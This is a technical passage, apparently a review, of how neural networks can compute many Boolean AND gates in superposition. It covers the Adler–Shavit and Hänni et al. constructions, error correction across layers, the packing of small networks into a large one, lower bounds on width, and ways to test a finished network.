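2. Build a matrix C₀ with d rows and m columns, in which the columns of a gate's two inputs both equal that gate's output code. Features that enter no gate get a column of zeros.
3. Give every neuron a bias of −1 and apply the ReLU.
4. Build a matrix D₁ with m' rows and d columns, whose row i averages the activations over the output code of gate i.
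5. Build a matrix C₁ with d rows and m' columns, which writes the value of each gate into a fresh random code for the next layer.

If D₀ is the decompression matrix for the incoming features, the whole computation is

x₁ = ReLU(C₁D₁·ReLU(C₀D₀x₀ + b)).

Apart from noise, each neuron in a gate's output code thus computes the one-neuron AND of the gate's two inputs.

There is no ReLU between C₀ and D₀, or between C₁ and D₁, so the builder can multiply each pair during construction and put only the product in the network. With 10,000 gates, 20,000 features and 4,000 neurons, C₀ and D₀ have 80 million entries each, while their product is a square matrix with 16 million. The builder keeps the large factors as a key to the network's mechanisms, because they record where each gate's inputs go.

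The noise comes from overlap between codes. With the same sizes, suppose every input and gate code has 10 neurons and two features are on. The 10 neurons of an absent feature overlap with those of the two present ones in 2 × 10 × 10/4,000 = 0.05 neurons on average, so its estimated bit averages 0.005 when it should be 0. This error is negligible by itself, but each neuron belongs to the output codes of about 25 gates and so reads about 50 features, whose errors add up to 0.25.

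This sum explains the square root in the result. As the layer widens, the number of features that each neuron reads and the error in each estimate both fall in proportion to 1/d. The noise therefore falls as 1/d², and four times as many gates need only twice as many neurons. With codes of 10 neurons and a mean noise of 0.25, the layer needs 40√m' neurons, which is more than the number of gates if the list has fewer than 1,600. The logarithm in the result comes from the size of the codes, which must grow with log m' to keep chance overlaps a small part of every code. A guarantee for every neuron and input also requires a mean noise below 0.25, which increases the width by a constant factor.

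### What the ReLU removes

Adler and Shavit argue that the first ReLU removes this noise if it is small. With the printed bias of −1, the ReLU does so only in neurons that read no present feature. A neuron that reads exactly one present feature has an input of 1 plus the noise. Subtracting 1 leaves the noise, which is never negative, so the ReLU passes it on.

The leftover noise has little effect when each input has one gate, but its effect on the next layer grows in proportion to the number of gates per input. A bias of −5/4 corrects for noise of at most 1/4. A neuron that reads one present feature then outputs 0, and a neuron that reads two present features outputs at least 3/4.

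Overlap between output codes adds another kind of noise after the ReLU. When a gate is true, its 10 neurons fire, and in the example each of these neurons is also in the codes of about 25 other gates. About 250 gates that should read 0 therefore read 0.1. Multiplying by C₁ then gives each neuron of the next layer the sum of the values of about 25 of the 10,000 gates, so the noise it receives is on average 250 × 0.1 × 25/10,000, or about 0.06.

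Averaging over each code and then writing into new codes therefore reduces the noise, even though both steps use overlapping codes. Two more ReLU layers remove the remaining noise. The first computes u = ReLU(t − 1/4) from each neuron's value t, and the second computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 2u). Values of t up to 1/4 become exactly 0, and values of 3/4 or more become exactly 1.

### Features that enter many gates

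A feature that enters several gates has to reach the output codes of all of them, so the builder sets its column in C₀ to the union of those codes. This causes errors if the feature enters many gates. In the athlete network, for example, Babe Ruth and Michael Jordan have opposite labels and share no neurons. If Ruth's first name were also Michael, that name would feed all six neurons, and the network would accept it with any of the eight last names.

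Adler and Shavit measure popularity by feature influence, the number of outputs that can change when the feature flips while the other bits stay fixed at some setting. For a list of distinct ANDs, feature influence is the number of gates the feature enters.

Suppose two features are both present and each is an input to t gates, with no gate in common. Each feature feeds about t·log m' neurons, and by chance the two sets overlap in about (t·log m')²/d neurons, all of which fire as they would for a true AND. For d = √m'·log m', this overlap is t²·log m'/√m'. When t reaches m'^(1/4), it is about log m' neurons, as many as in a genuine output code. For larger t, it grows as t² and soon far exceeds the size of a code.

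With 10,000 gates, m'^(1/4) is 10. In the network with 4,000 neurons, two features share two or three neurons by chance if each has 10 gates, and almost 200 if each has 100. A feature with 1,000 gates feeds 92% of the neurons, and if two such features are present, more than four fifths of the layer fires.

Adler and Shavit call a feature light if it enters at most m'^(1/4) gates and heavy if it enters more. A heavy feature needs an input code, a random set that includes each neuron with probability m'^(−1/4). The set doesn't depend on the feature's gates, so the feature can enter any number of gates without feeding more neurons. Two heavy features share about d/√m' = log m' neurons, and the row of D₁ for their AND averages over those neurons. This is the random-subset method of the universal AND layer, except that the builder makes readouts only for the gates on the list.

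Input codes work only for a limited number of features, because they are much larger than a single output code. If every feature had an input code, each neuron would read about m·m'^(−1/4) features. The error in each estimated bit is of order 1/√m', so the noise would be of order m/m'^(3/4), which is small enough only if m is at most about m'^(3/4). There are always few enough heavy features to meet this condition. Since m' gates have 2m' inputs in total, at most 2m'^(3/4) features can enter at least m'^(1/4) gates each. For 10,000 gates, that is 2,000 features. There can be far more light features, so they need output codes.

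### Gates with one light and one heavy input

The remaining gates, which combine a light feature with a heavy one, are the hardest to build. The natural solution is to give the heavy feature an input code and send each of its light partners to a random part of that code. Each neuron in the code then also receives input from a share of the light partners, along with the errors in their estimates.

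This stops working when a heavy feature has too many light partners. In the example, each light partner uses a tenth of the heavy feature's code. If a heavy feature has 100 light partners, each neuron in its code reads about 10 and receives noise of about 0.05. With 5,000 partners, each neuron reads 500 and receives noise of about 2.5, which is more than the signal. Adler and Shavit therefore put features that enter more than √m' gates in a separate class, called super heavy. They give each super-heavy feature a dense code that covers a fixed fraction of all the neurons and spread the light features thinly over the whole layer.

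| Inputs of the gate | Neurons that the builder gives them |
|---|---|
| two light features | a random output code for the gate, which both inputs feed |
| two heavy features | a random input code for each feature, containing each neuron with probability m'^(−1/4) |
| a light feature and a heavy one with at most √m' gates | an input code for the heavy feature, and a random part of that code for the light one |
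| a light feature and a super-heavy one | a dense code for the super-heavy feature, and a sparse random code for the light one |

In every case the two inputs of a gate share of order log m' neurons, and the readout averages over them.

Dense codes also cause errors when two super-heavy features are present. A fixed fraction of the neurons reads both features and fires, which would wrongly make many gates with a light input true. To prevent this, the builder adds a switch neuron that reads every super-heavy feature with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 only when two of them are present. D₁ then subtracts a large number from every gate in this part of the network, which forces them all to 0. This is correct because at most two features are on at once, so when both are super heavy, no gate with a light input should be true. The part of the network that handles two heavy inputs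 computes the AND of the two super-heavy features, and the switch does not affect it.

To keep noise from triggering the switch, the input encoding gives each super-heavy feature log m' neurons that no other feature uses. At most √m' features can be super heavy within this part of the list, so these neurons fit into a width of order √m'·log m'.

Each part of the list gets its own neurons, so the parts don't interfere. A feature used by gates in more than one part goes to each of those parts. The previous layer's matrix C₁ can sort the features this way, and in the first layer an extra compression step can do it. There are only four parts, so dividing the list changes the total width by at most a constant factor.

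### The result and its cost

In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Adler and Shavit state that a network can compute any list of m' pairwise ANDs with on the order of √m'·log m' neurons and m'·log²m' parameters. The network needs only a constant number of layers, and its outputs are exactly 0 or 1 after thresholding. An unlucky draw of the random codes can produce a faulty network, but the builder can test it on every pair of features and draw new codes if any answer is wrong.

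All of this assumes that at most two features are on. Many parts of the construction work for any fixed number of active features, but the switch does not. If two super-heavy features and one light feature are on, the switch erases gates that should be true.

The general remedy is to make copies of the network in pairs and assign each feature to one copy in each pair at random, with equal probability. A copy computes only the gates whose inputs are both assigned to it, and it shuts off if it contains three or more active features. The network adds up each gate's results across all the copies and caps the total at 1. It gets a true gate right if at least one copy contains the gate's two active inputs and no other active feature.

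With s features on, one division into two copies isolates a given pair with probability 1/2^(s−1), because the pair must land together and the other s − 2 features must all land in the other copy. To isolate every pair in every possible set of s features, the construction needs of order s·2^s·log m copies. For 1,000 features, a union bound gives about 70 divisions when three features are on and about 29,500 when ten are. Each copy holds only about a quarter of the gates and can be roughly half as wide as the full network, but the total width still grows exponentially with s. The network computes in superposition only while s is at most of order log m'.

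A builder who chooses the list of gates can avoid much of this overhead. If every feature enters only a few gates, the network needs no input codes, dense codes or switch, and for a small fixed s it needs no copies. The builder can also make gates with k > 2 inputs by arranging pairwise ANDs in a tree, which multiplies the depth by about log k.

### Compared with the random-subset approach

Adler and Shavit criticise the random-subset construction of the January 2024 post for giving each input and output its own coordinate, which avoids much of the difficulty. They also object that it is limited to one layer, because its errors would accumulate, and that it comes without lower bounds. Hänni and colleagues answer the objections about inputs and depth in a later paper. Adler and Shavit's remaining objection to that paper is the network width, which they give as m'^(2/3) times an unspecified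 number of logarithmic factors.

The size of the codes is a better explanation for the difference in width than exact outputs, which Shi and colleagues rule out because rounding makes the approximate readouts exact too. In an appendix, Hänni and colleagues build a network for a chosen list that also gives each gate a random set of neurons. They treat the features as points of a graph and the gates as lines between them, then split the graph into balanced pieces to handle features that appear in many gates.

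However, their sets have about √(d/s) neurons each, far more than log m'. A neuron shared by two codes shifts a readout by one over the code size, so large codes give a small readout error, of order s/√d. But with large codes each neuron also serves more gates, which requires a wider layer. Small codes need less width but allow larger errors before thresholding.

Hänni and colleagues also give each connection between a feature and a neuron a random sign, +1 or −1. The errors from absent features then tend to cancel, whereas with weights of 0 and 1 they always add up. The drawback is that only about a quarter of the neurons in each set, those where both inputs have a positive sign, can detect the AND.

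The advantage in width appears only in very large networks. If every constant is 1 and the unspecified logarithms are left out, √m'·log m' becomes smaller than m'^(2/3) once the list exceeds about 24 million gates. The real constants and logarithms could make that threshold much higher or lower.

When more features are active, the random-subset approach is better. With separate input coordinates, its width grows as s³, so going from three active features to ten multiplies the width by about 37. In Adler and Shavit's general construction, the same increase multiplies the number of copies by more than 400. Because a random-subset layer covers every pair, the builder can also choose the gates after fixing the weights.

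The random-subset approach also includes the result about Gaussian weights, which Adler and Shavit call "important and elegant" but do not match with a comparable result of their own. Random weights are very unlikely to produce an output code of log m' neurons, because the same two features have to feed the same small set of neurons, and nothing in a random layer makes them do so.

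## Keeping errors bounded through many layers

Each layer of a deep network computes with the previous layer's slightly wrong readouts, and the errors grow even if the layers only copy. Suppose d = 10,000 neurons hold m = 31,250 features, of which s = 4 are present, and each layer only moves the features into a fresh random code. The codes overlap, so a readout of the first code is typically off by √(s/d) = 0.02. After a copy, each readout keeps its old error and gains a small share of the error in every other feature. This multiplies the mean squared error by 1 + m/d, or about 4.1, and the overlaps in the new code add another 0.02². The typical error is 0.045 in the second code, 0.19 in the fourth and 0.39 in the fifth, where rounding at 1/2 gets about one feature in ten wrong.

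The ReLUs in an AND layer remove some of this noise, but Hänni and colleagues warn that the error may still grow exponentially with depth. They therefore follow every AND layer with a correction layer, which only reduces the noise in the code and computes no gates.

### The correction layer

The input is a vector x whose readouts are all within ε of the true bits, at most s of which are 1. The layer writes the same bits into a new code in four steps:

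1. For each feature, draw a random code with one entry per neuron. The entry is +1 with probability p/2, −1 with probability p/2 and 0 otherwise, where p = 1/√(sd).
2. Estimate every feature from x, multiply each estimate by the feature's new code, and add up the results. A single d × d matrix does all of this.
3. Round each of the d sums with a staircase function.
4. To read a feature from the result, multiply the neuron values by the entries of its code, add them up, and divide by the number of nonzero entries.

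The staircase consists of copies of a single step,

step(t) = 3·ReLU(t − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(t − 2/3),

which is 0 for t up to 1/3, rises to 1 at t = 2/3 and stays there. The full function is

step(t) + step(t − 1) − step(−t) − step(−t − 1).

If t is less than 1/3 away from an integer between −2 and 2, the function returns that integer exactly. It uses eight ReLUs, so the correction layer has 8d neurons. The stated width omits this constant factor of 8.

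With d = 10,000 and s = 4, each code has about 50 nonzero entries, so four present features should set about 200 neurons to +1 or −1 and leave the others at 0. Because the correct sums are integers, rounding removes any noise below 1/3. The output then depends only on the true bits, not on errors from earlier layers. The layer also stays small because it rounds d neuron values instead of m feature estimates.

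### Interference and collisions

The rounding can fail because of interference. Each neuron belongs to about mp = m/√(sd) codes and collects the errors in all those features' estimates. The random signs make most of these errors cancel, so the total is typically about

ε·√(m/√(sd)).

With 31,250 features, a neuron belongs to about 156 codes. If each estimate is off by 0.04, the total error is about 0.5, because the signs of the weights make the errors partly cancel. If the weights were 0 and 1 and the errors were all positive, the total would be 6.25. The cancellation requires signs that are independent of the incoming errors, so the builder has to draw a new code for every correction layer.

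Collisions, in which present features share a neuron, can also cause failures. Two features on one neuron don't affect the rounding, since their sum is −2, 0 or 2 and the staircase preserves all three values. But if three features with the same sign share a neuron, the staircase turns their sum of 3 into 2. In the example, this happens on about one input in 800. The error of 1 in that neuron shifts the readouts that use it by about 1/50.

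Even when every neuron rounds correctly, the readouts are not exact. An absent feature shares about one of its 50 neurons with the four present features, so its readout is typically off by 1/50. In general, this error is of order √(s/d), up to a logarithmic factor, and the next layer starts with it.

The same overlap is why each code has about √(d/s) neurons. Smaller codes overlap less often, but a single shared neuron then shifts a readout by more than √(s/d). Larger codes hardly improve the readouts, and each neuron collects more interference because it belongs to more codes.

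Some readout error is unavoidable. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* proves that, for any code with m > d and any linear readouts scaled to give 1 for their own feature, at least one feature leaks into another's readout by √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))) or more. In the example this is about 0.008. The lemma in the main text of Hänni and colleagues does not account for this limit. Taken literally, it implies that a correction layer can divide any sufficiently small error by a large factor, so a few such layers in a row would push the error below the minimum. Their appendix has a more careful version, in which the output error is of order √(s/d)·log d.

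### The noise budget

The interference must stay below 1/3, so the correction layer can tolerate an input error of order (sd)^(1/4)/m^(1/2). Hänni and colleagues state a bound that is smaller by a factor of √s, d^(1/4)/(m^(1/2)·s^(1/4)). Their proof doesn't need the smaller bound, but using it is safe.

The AND layer delivers an error of order s/√d. This is larger than the correction layer's √(s/d) because s present features can make about s² pairs true. Setting the delivered error equal to the printed tolerance gives the largest number of features:

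m = d^(3/2)/s^(5/2).

For d = 10,000 and s = 4, this is 31,250. The tolerance that follows from the proof gives (d/s)^(3/2), or 125,000. The table shows the budget for 31,250 features, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

| Layer | Input error it tolerates | Readout error it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| AND | (sd)^(1/4)/m^(1/2) = 0.08 | s/√d = 0.04 |
| correction | d^(1/4)/(m^(1/2)·s^(1/4)) = 0.04 | √(s/d) = 0.02 |

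These figures show how the quantities scale, but a network of this size would not work. As calculated above, estimates that are off by 0.04 give each neuron noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In about half the neurons, the noise would exceed 1/3, the most that the staircase can remove. To keep three standard deviations of noise within that limit, the builder would have to reduce m to about 1,500, far fewer than the number of neurons. If the AND layer's typical error is s/√d, a network with s = 4 and this safety margin can hold more features than neurons only if each layer has more than about 420,000 neurons.

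### Circuits of any polynomial depth

Hänni and colleagues combine the two kinds of layer to prove a theorem about deep circuits. The circuit has L layers of m gates each, where L can be as large as any fixed power of m. The theorem covers inputs for which at most s bits are 1 in each layer of the circuit. The network that computes the circuit has width of order m^(2/3)·s², up to logarithmic factors, and depth 2L, since each layer of gates needs one AND layer and one correction layer.

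Solving the noise budget for the width gives m^(2/3)·s^(5/3), which is about 10,000 neurons for 31,250 features and s = 4. The published width is larger, at about 15,900 neurons. A network with one neuron per gate needs m neurons, so if we ignore constants and logarithms, superposition at the published width saves neurons only when m is greater than s⁶. That threshold is 4,096 gates per layer for s = 4 and a million for s = 10.

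The theorem also allows the network to fail on a negligible fraction of inputs, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/m. An unlucky draw of the random codes can make the network fail on a particular input at some layer, but the chance is negligible at each layer and stays negligible when summed over all layers. This exception is unnecessary when s is fixed. There are then at most about m^s sparse inputs, so the chance that a random network fails on any of them is also negligible, and some network must be right on all of them.

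### How complete the proof is

An update to *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* describes the paper as culminating in "a formal proof" for circuits of arbitrary depth. But the paper gives only a three-sentence sketch of that proof, and the appendix does not expand on it.

The last step of the proof for the correction layer breaks off mid-sentence, but the preceding estimates are enough to finish it.

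The AND layer for a chosen list of gates has more serious problems. Its theorem requires

ε²·m·d·√(d/s)

to be small, where ε is the input error. But the correction layer delivers ε = √(s/d), which turns this expression into m·√(sd). That is greater than 1 for every network, and widening the network makes it worse. The product m·d is probably a misprint for m/d. A neuron belongs to (m/d)·√(d/s) codes, so the corrected expression is the variance of the noise that it collects. The condition then allows an input error of order (sd)^(1/4)/m^(1/2), as in the table.

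The proof also has gaps where features enter many gates. Hänni and colleagues want to split the list into a few balanced pieces, but the sentence that says this is possible is unfinished. A builder can fill this gap by grouping features by the number of gates they enter, so that the numbers within a group differ by at most a factor of two. There are about log₂m groups, so the number of pieces is of order log²m.

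A harder problem is that a piece can be too large for the construction. Each piece has two sides, and every gate takes one input from each side. The construction divides the neurons equally among the features on the smaller side, then places codes of about √d/s neurons within each share. This works only if the smaller side has at most s√d features. With d = 10,000 and s = 4, the codes have 25 neurons and the limit is 400 features. A piece with 1,000 features on each side, each entering 30 gates, exceeds that limit.

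The layer with Gaussian weights can avoid these gaps when s is fixed, because its error stays of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, however many gates a feature enters. Alternating such layers with correction layers gives the same width, of order m^(2/3). If the number of present features varies, adding the network that equalises the input lengths brings the total depth to 4L. The theorem's width therefore seems right for fixed s, although the published proof does not establish it.

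The notes after the length-equalising network are also unfinished, but they matter less because the deep theorem does not depend on them. They still contain the placeholder "EXPAND" and include a requirement that the expected readout be 1 in a case where the AND is 0.

### Exact thresholding

Adler and Shavit require exact bits, whereas Hänni and colleagues accept small readout errors. Both networks handle noise between layers in much the same way. They apply a steep function to the neuron values, and the results depend only on the true bits if the noise was small enough. The error that remains in Hänni and colleagues' network comes from reading overlapping codes with a weighted sum, and rounding the readout removes it.

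The designs differ more in the size of their codes. In the example, Adler and Shavit's codes would have about 10 neurons instead of 50, so each neuron would be in about 31 codes instead of 156. That allows nearly d² gates, compared with d^(3/2) for Hänni and colleagues.

### Packing whole small networks into a larger one

The methods for gates also extend to larger computations. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) embed T small networks in one large network. Each small network has q neurons per layer and the large one has d. Tq is greater than d, so the small networks have to share neurons. At most s small networks are active on any input. The others receive zeros and should output zeros.

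Each weight matrix of the large network is a sum with one term per small network:

W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_T w_T U_T.

The matrix U_t reads the activations of small network t from the large layer, w_t holds that network's weights, and E_t writes the result to the neurons assigned to it. Bushnaq and Mendel concluded that the number of small networks that fit depends on their total number of parameters, not their number of neurons.

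The error calculation in *Circuits in Superposition* was wrong for networks with several layers. A commenter agreed with the result for one layer but found that the noise grows too much from layer to layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) published a corrected construction in *Circuits in Superposition 2*.

The error grows because a small network's weights remain in the sum when the network is inactive. Signals from the active networks leak into the inactive ones through shared neurons. The inactive networks multiply this leakage by their weights and write it back, and some of it reaches the active networks as noise in the next layer. Without suppression, the error grows by a factor of about √(Tq/d) per layer, as in the copying example but with Tq small neurons in place of m features.

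Linsefors and Bushnaq assign several large neurons to each small neuron and average over them. Two small neurons in the same small network never share a large neuron, and two from different small networks share at most one. They also reshuffle the assignment at every layer, because otherwise small networks that leaked into each other once would keep doing so.

They also require each small network's neurons to stay at exactly 0 while that network is inactive, despite small amounts of noise. A neuron in the large network that only inactive small networks use then outputs 0 as well. Noise can pass only through the neurons that active networks use, which are a small fraction of the layer.

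With this suppression, the typical error in an inactive network stays at about √(sq/d) in every layer. In an active network, from layer 2 onward, it is about

√((l − 1)·s·T·q²/d²)

at layer l. The error therefore grows only as the square root of the depth. Keeping it small for every active network and every input limits T to about d²/(s²q²), up to logarithms. Since Tq² is the number of weights per layer in all the small networks together, they can have at most about 1/s² as many weights as the large network.

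For small networks of a fixed size, this limit grows as d², whereas the circuits of Hänni and colleagues grow as d^(3/2). The two results concern different tasks, because the small networks run side by side without using each other's outputs, while gates in a circuit take other gates' outputs as inputs. Linsefors and Bushnaq caution that their count may not apply to small networks that interact.

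The main error first appears in layer 2, because the builder can place the inputs wherever the first layer needs them. An experiment with a single computational layer therefore misses the main difficulty. Linsefors saw signs of this in preliminary training runs, where one-layer networks learned sparse connections between circuits and neurons only when the inputs contained added noise.

### A hand-coded test

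*Rotations in Superposition* tests the corrected construction by embedding 557 small networks, each with four neurons per layer, in a large network with 1,000 neurons per layer. Six neurons in the large network represent each neuron in a small network. Every small network rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle, five times in a row.

A plain rotation doesn't ignore small inputs, so it violates the requirement on inactive networks. Each small network therefore also carries an on-indicator α, a bit that is 1 when the network is active, and performs the rotation only when α is 1. Two neurons refresh the indicator at every layer:

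ReLU(2α − 1/2) − ReLU(2α − 3/2).

The result is 0 for α up to 1/4 and 1 for α of 3/4 or more. A single neuron computing ReLU(2α − 1) would also map 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, but each layer would then double any error in an indicator near 1. The rounding does not correct errors in the rotated vector. It works only for values from a discrete set, so correcting the vectors this way would require a fixed list of allowed angles.

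Once its error reaches 1, a small network does no better than always predicting the average. With one network active, the typical error stays below 1 for four of the five rotations, and the errors of all 557 networks stay below 1 for the first two. With two active, all the errors stay below 1 only for the first rotation. With three active, at least one network's error reaches 1 on some input at the first rotation.

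The thresholds explain much of this decline. Sharing one neuron with an active network shifts an inactive network's indicator by 1/6, which is below the limit of 1/4. Sharing neurons with two active networks usually shifts it by 1/3, which is above the limit, so part of the error gets through. When two networks are active, this should affect about ten of the 555 inactive ones on average. Their neurons then switch on and let through more noise, which switches on further neurons. The post calls this runaway process a "seizure", and its formulas underestimate the error once one begins.

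*Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a construction that has zero error when exactly one small network is active, though it does not directly extend to several active networks.

The test network breaks down far below its theoretical capacity. Its small networks have 8,912 weights per layer in total, less than 1% of the large network's million. In a comment under the post, one of its authors says the construction is reliable when Tq²/d² is below 0.004. For this network, that means fewer than 250 small networks. Together they need at most 1,000 neurons per layer, so each could have its own neurons. At this width, the construction is therefore reliable only where superposition is unnecessary. If the same limit held for layers of 10,000 neurons, almost 25,000 small networks would fit, about ten times as many as without sharing neurons.

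## Choosing a width and testing the built network

A builder can calculate a lower bound on the number of neurons before drawing any weights. Adler and Shavit's counting argument shows that a design that can compute any ordered list of a million gates needs at least log₂(1,000,000!) bits of parameters, or about 1.85 × 10⁷. At eight bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, enough to fill a square matrix 1,520 neurons wide.

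The formal proof uses the network to send messages. A sender and a receiver agree on the design and number all the lists. To send a number, the sender transmits parameters that make the network compute the list with that number. The receiver runs the network on every input to find which list it computes, then looks up that list's number. If most lists had parameter settings shorter than their numbers, this scheme would compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible. The parameters can be more than 20 bits shorter than the number for fewer than one list in a million.

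The width needed depends on the assumed depth and precision, as Shi and colleagues note. A network with two square matrices of eight-bit weights would need 1,075 neurons per layer, and one with a single matrix of four-bit weights would need 2,150. The known constructions are much wider. With output codes of 10 neurons, as in the earlier example, computing a million gates takes about 40,000 neurons.

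### Ignoring the order and allowing errors

The bound is lower if the order of the outputs doesn't matter or if the network is allowed to make mistakes. The table's figures are for a million gates and one square matrix of eight-bit weights.

| What the design must be able to compute | Bits | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| any million pairs of 10,000 features, in any order | 25.6 million | 1,790 |
| one fixed set of a million pairs, in any order | 18.5 million | 1,520 |
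| the same, with errors on up to 10% of the test inputs | 14.5 million | 1,350 |
| any million pairs of 10,000 features, ignoring the order | 7.1 million | 940 |
| the same, with errors on up to an eighth of the test inputs | 0.18 million | 150 |

Errors lower the bound only if they are the same on every run. If the mistakes are random and change from run to run, the receiver can run the network several times and take the majority answer, so the bound stays the same. If the network is always wrong on certain inputs, the receiver has to choose the list that best fits the outputs. This works only for lists that differ from each other on more than twice the share of inputs the network is allowed to get wrong. There are fewer such lists, so the bound is lower.

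For ordered lists, this argument uses one test input per gate, with only that gate's two features present. Random pairs would make the task too easy, because a million gates cover only 2% of the pairs of 10,000 features, and a network that always outputs zeros would be right on the other 98%.

All these figures are for a design that can handle a whole family of lists, not for one particular list, and they assume that the builder fixes the readouts before choosing the list. The figure of 1,520 neurons does not apply to the random-subset layer, because its weights are the same for every list and the readout vectors contain all the information about which gates to compute.

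### Reading ANDs from a random code

Lower bounds rule out some widths but do not show that any width is sufficient. *The Ball and the Box* by Li and colleagues gives thresholds for the number of dimensions needed in one step of the computation, reading every pairwise AND from a vector that stores the features in superposition. The thresholds are sharp for large networks, meaning that slightly more dimensions are enough and slightly fewer are not.

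Each feature has a random Gaussian direction with a length close to 1. To compute an AND, a unit adds the estimated bits of its two features and outputs 1 if the sum is above a cutoff. Each estimate has noise of about √(s/d). The natural cutoff is 3/2, the midpoint between the noise-free sums of 1 when one feature is present and 2 when both are.

Most errors come from pairs with one feature present and one absent. Their sum should be 1, but noise can push it above 3/2. With 10 features present out of a million, there are about ten million such pairs.

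Two quantities determine how large the noise gets:

λ₁ = √(2 log s) and λ₀ = √(2 log(m − s)).

In units of √(s/d), λ₁ and λ₀ are roughly the largest noise values among the present and absent features, respectively. In the example they are 2.15 and 5.26, so the largest total noise in any of the ten million pairs is about their sum, 7.40 units. To keep it below 1/2, the vector needs 4s(λ₁ + λ₀)² dimensions, or about 2,190.

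A stricter requirement is that the expected number of wrong gates tends to zero. This number is the same as if every pair had its own independent noise. The largest total among ten million independent pairs would be about √2·√(λ₁² + λ₀²), or 8.03 units, which raises the required width to 2,580 dimensions.

The paper's title comes from a plot of each pair's two noise values. Independent pairs would fill a disc, or a ball when gates have more inputs. The real pairs share noise values, so they fill a rectangle, or box, that fits inside the disc. The difference disappears if no two gates share a feature.

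Raising the cutoff above 3/2 saves more dimensions. Only 45 pairs have both features present, so their largest noise is smaller than that of the ten million pairs with one present. A higher cutoff leaves more room for noise in the larger group. For every gate to be right, the cutoff must lie between 1 + (λ₁ + λ₀)√(s/d) and 2 − 2λ₁√(s/d). Such a cutoff exists once d exceeds s(3λ₁ + λ₀)², which is about 1,370. At that width, the cutoff is about 1.63.

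| Requirement | Cutoff at 3/2 | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| expected number of wrong gates tends to 0 | 8s(λ₁² + λ₀²) = 2,580 | 2s(√2·λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² = 1,520 |
| chance that every gate is right tends to 1 | 4s(λ₁ + λ₀)² = 2,190 | s(3λ₁ + λ₀)² = 1,370 |

The 1,520 dimensions in this table match the 1,520 neurons of the counting bound only by coincidence.

Capacity depends heavily on the cutoff. With 1,370 dimensions and the cutoff left at 3/2, the same formulas allow fewer than a thousand features instead of a million.

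### The thresholds at a practical size

The formulas describe a limit in which s and m both grow, but here s is only ten present features. The simpler limiting expressions mentioned earlier, from 2s·log m to 16s·log m, are even less suitable here. The smallest would give 276 dimensions instead of 1,370.

Li and colleagues also derive the exact distribution of the noise, which gives estimates for this example. With 2,190 dimensions and a cutoff of 3/2, all gates are correct on about 90% of random inputs. The other inputs have about 30 wrong gates each, so the average over all inputs is still about three. Errors cluster this way because one present feature with unusually large noise can cause errors in many pairs at once. With 1,370 dimensions and a well-placed cutoff, about 85% of inputs have no errors, and greater reliability requires more dimensions.

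### Dimensions and neurons

These thresholds count only the dimensions of the stored vector. They leave out the readout units, one per gate, so a gate for every pair of a million features would require half a trillion more units. The figure of 1,370 is therefore an estimate for the vector that carries the features into the AND layer, not the width of the layer itself.

The vector that carries the results may have to be wider. When ten features are present, 45 ANDs are true, and the next layer must pick these out from half a trillion possible ANDs. The paper's formula gives about 4,600 dimensions for reading each result separately with the best cutoff. Any other content in the vector also adds noise. If only a quarter of the active directions belong to the features being read, and the rest are independent of them, the vector needs four times as many dimensions.

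The builder can save dimensions by using more units. Recovering each feature separately takes s(λ₁ + λ₀)² dimensions, or about 550, and exact ANDs can then take the recovered bits as inputs. But this adds a million threshold units before the first AND.

### Simulations at very large sizes

Li and colleagues tested their formulas on codes far too large to build. A few of the largest and smallest noise values determine whether every gate is correct, so the simulation draws only these values for the absent features, without constructing the code. Each trial represents a new random code and input.

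In one series of trials, 1,024 of about 1.1 trillion features were present. With 369,072 dimensions, a cutoff that left equal room on both sides got every gate right in 3,984 of 4,096 trials, compared with two trials for the midpoint cutoff.

With 273,387 dimensions and the better cutoff, at least one gate was wrong in 85% of trials. The expected number of wrong gates was 427, but there were about 6 × 10²³ gates, so the average error per gate was 7.1 × 10⁻²². Almost all the gates had two absent inputs, which made them easy to get right. Someone who checked only the average error would miss that the network failed on most inputs.

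The opposite problem arose in another case, where 1,024 of 1,024⁶⁴ features were present. All 4,096 trials were free of errors, but the expected number of wrong gates was 2.8 × 10¹⁹. The average came entirely from extremely rare trials with enormous numbers of errors, which a sample of this size would almost never include.

Even when a sample contains failures, its average can be far from the true average. In the trials with 369,072 dimensions, the sample average was 0.063 wrong gates with a standard error of 0.011, while the exact calculation gave 0.327. The share of inputs with any error is easier to estimate by sampling.

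The simulations also indicate how much margin to add to the width. At the centre of the transition, the better cutoff succeeds in only about 15% of trials. Reaching a 99% success rate takes about 2.20 times as many dimensions as the centre when 64 features are present, 1.54 times as many when 1,024 are present, and 1.22 times as many when about a million are present. In each case, the total number of features is the fourth power of the number present.

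### Testing every input, or a sample

The success rates above are averages for a design over random codes. A built network has only one set of codes, and an unlucky draw can make it much worse than average, so the finished network needs to be tested itself.

With 1,000 features, Adler and Shavit's test of every pair takes 499,500 inputs, plus 1,001 for single features and the empty input. There are 166 million inputs with three features present and 41 billion with four. With 10 features present out of a million, there are about 3 × 10⁵³ inputs, so the builder has to test a sample of them.

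Checking all the gates on one input can be much cheaper. If each readout is the sum of two feature values and every gate has the same cutoff, three comparisons are enough:

- The two largest values among the absent features must add up to no more than the cutoff.
- The largest value among the present features plus the largest among the absent ones must also be no more than the cutoff.
- The two smallest values among the present features must add up to more than the cutoff.

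For a million features, this replaces half a trillion checks with one pass through a million values. It works for any code, random or not, but not for the random-subset layer, where each gate's readout averages its own group of neurons.

The comparisons also show how close the network came to failing. Li and colleagues recommend recording this margin for every input, because the distribution of margins is informative even when no gate fails. For their random codes, the builder can fit a curve to the margins and estimate failure rates too low to measure directly from the sample.

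If 3,000 random inputs produce no failure, the true failure rate is below 0.1% with about 95% confidence. This bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way. The sample should also include, for each gate, an input with only that gate's two features present, since random inputs may never make a particular gate true.

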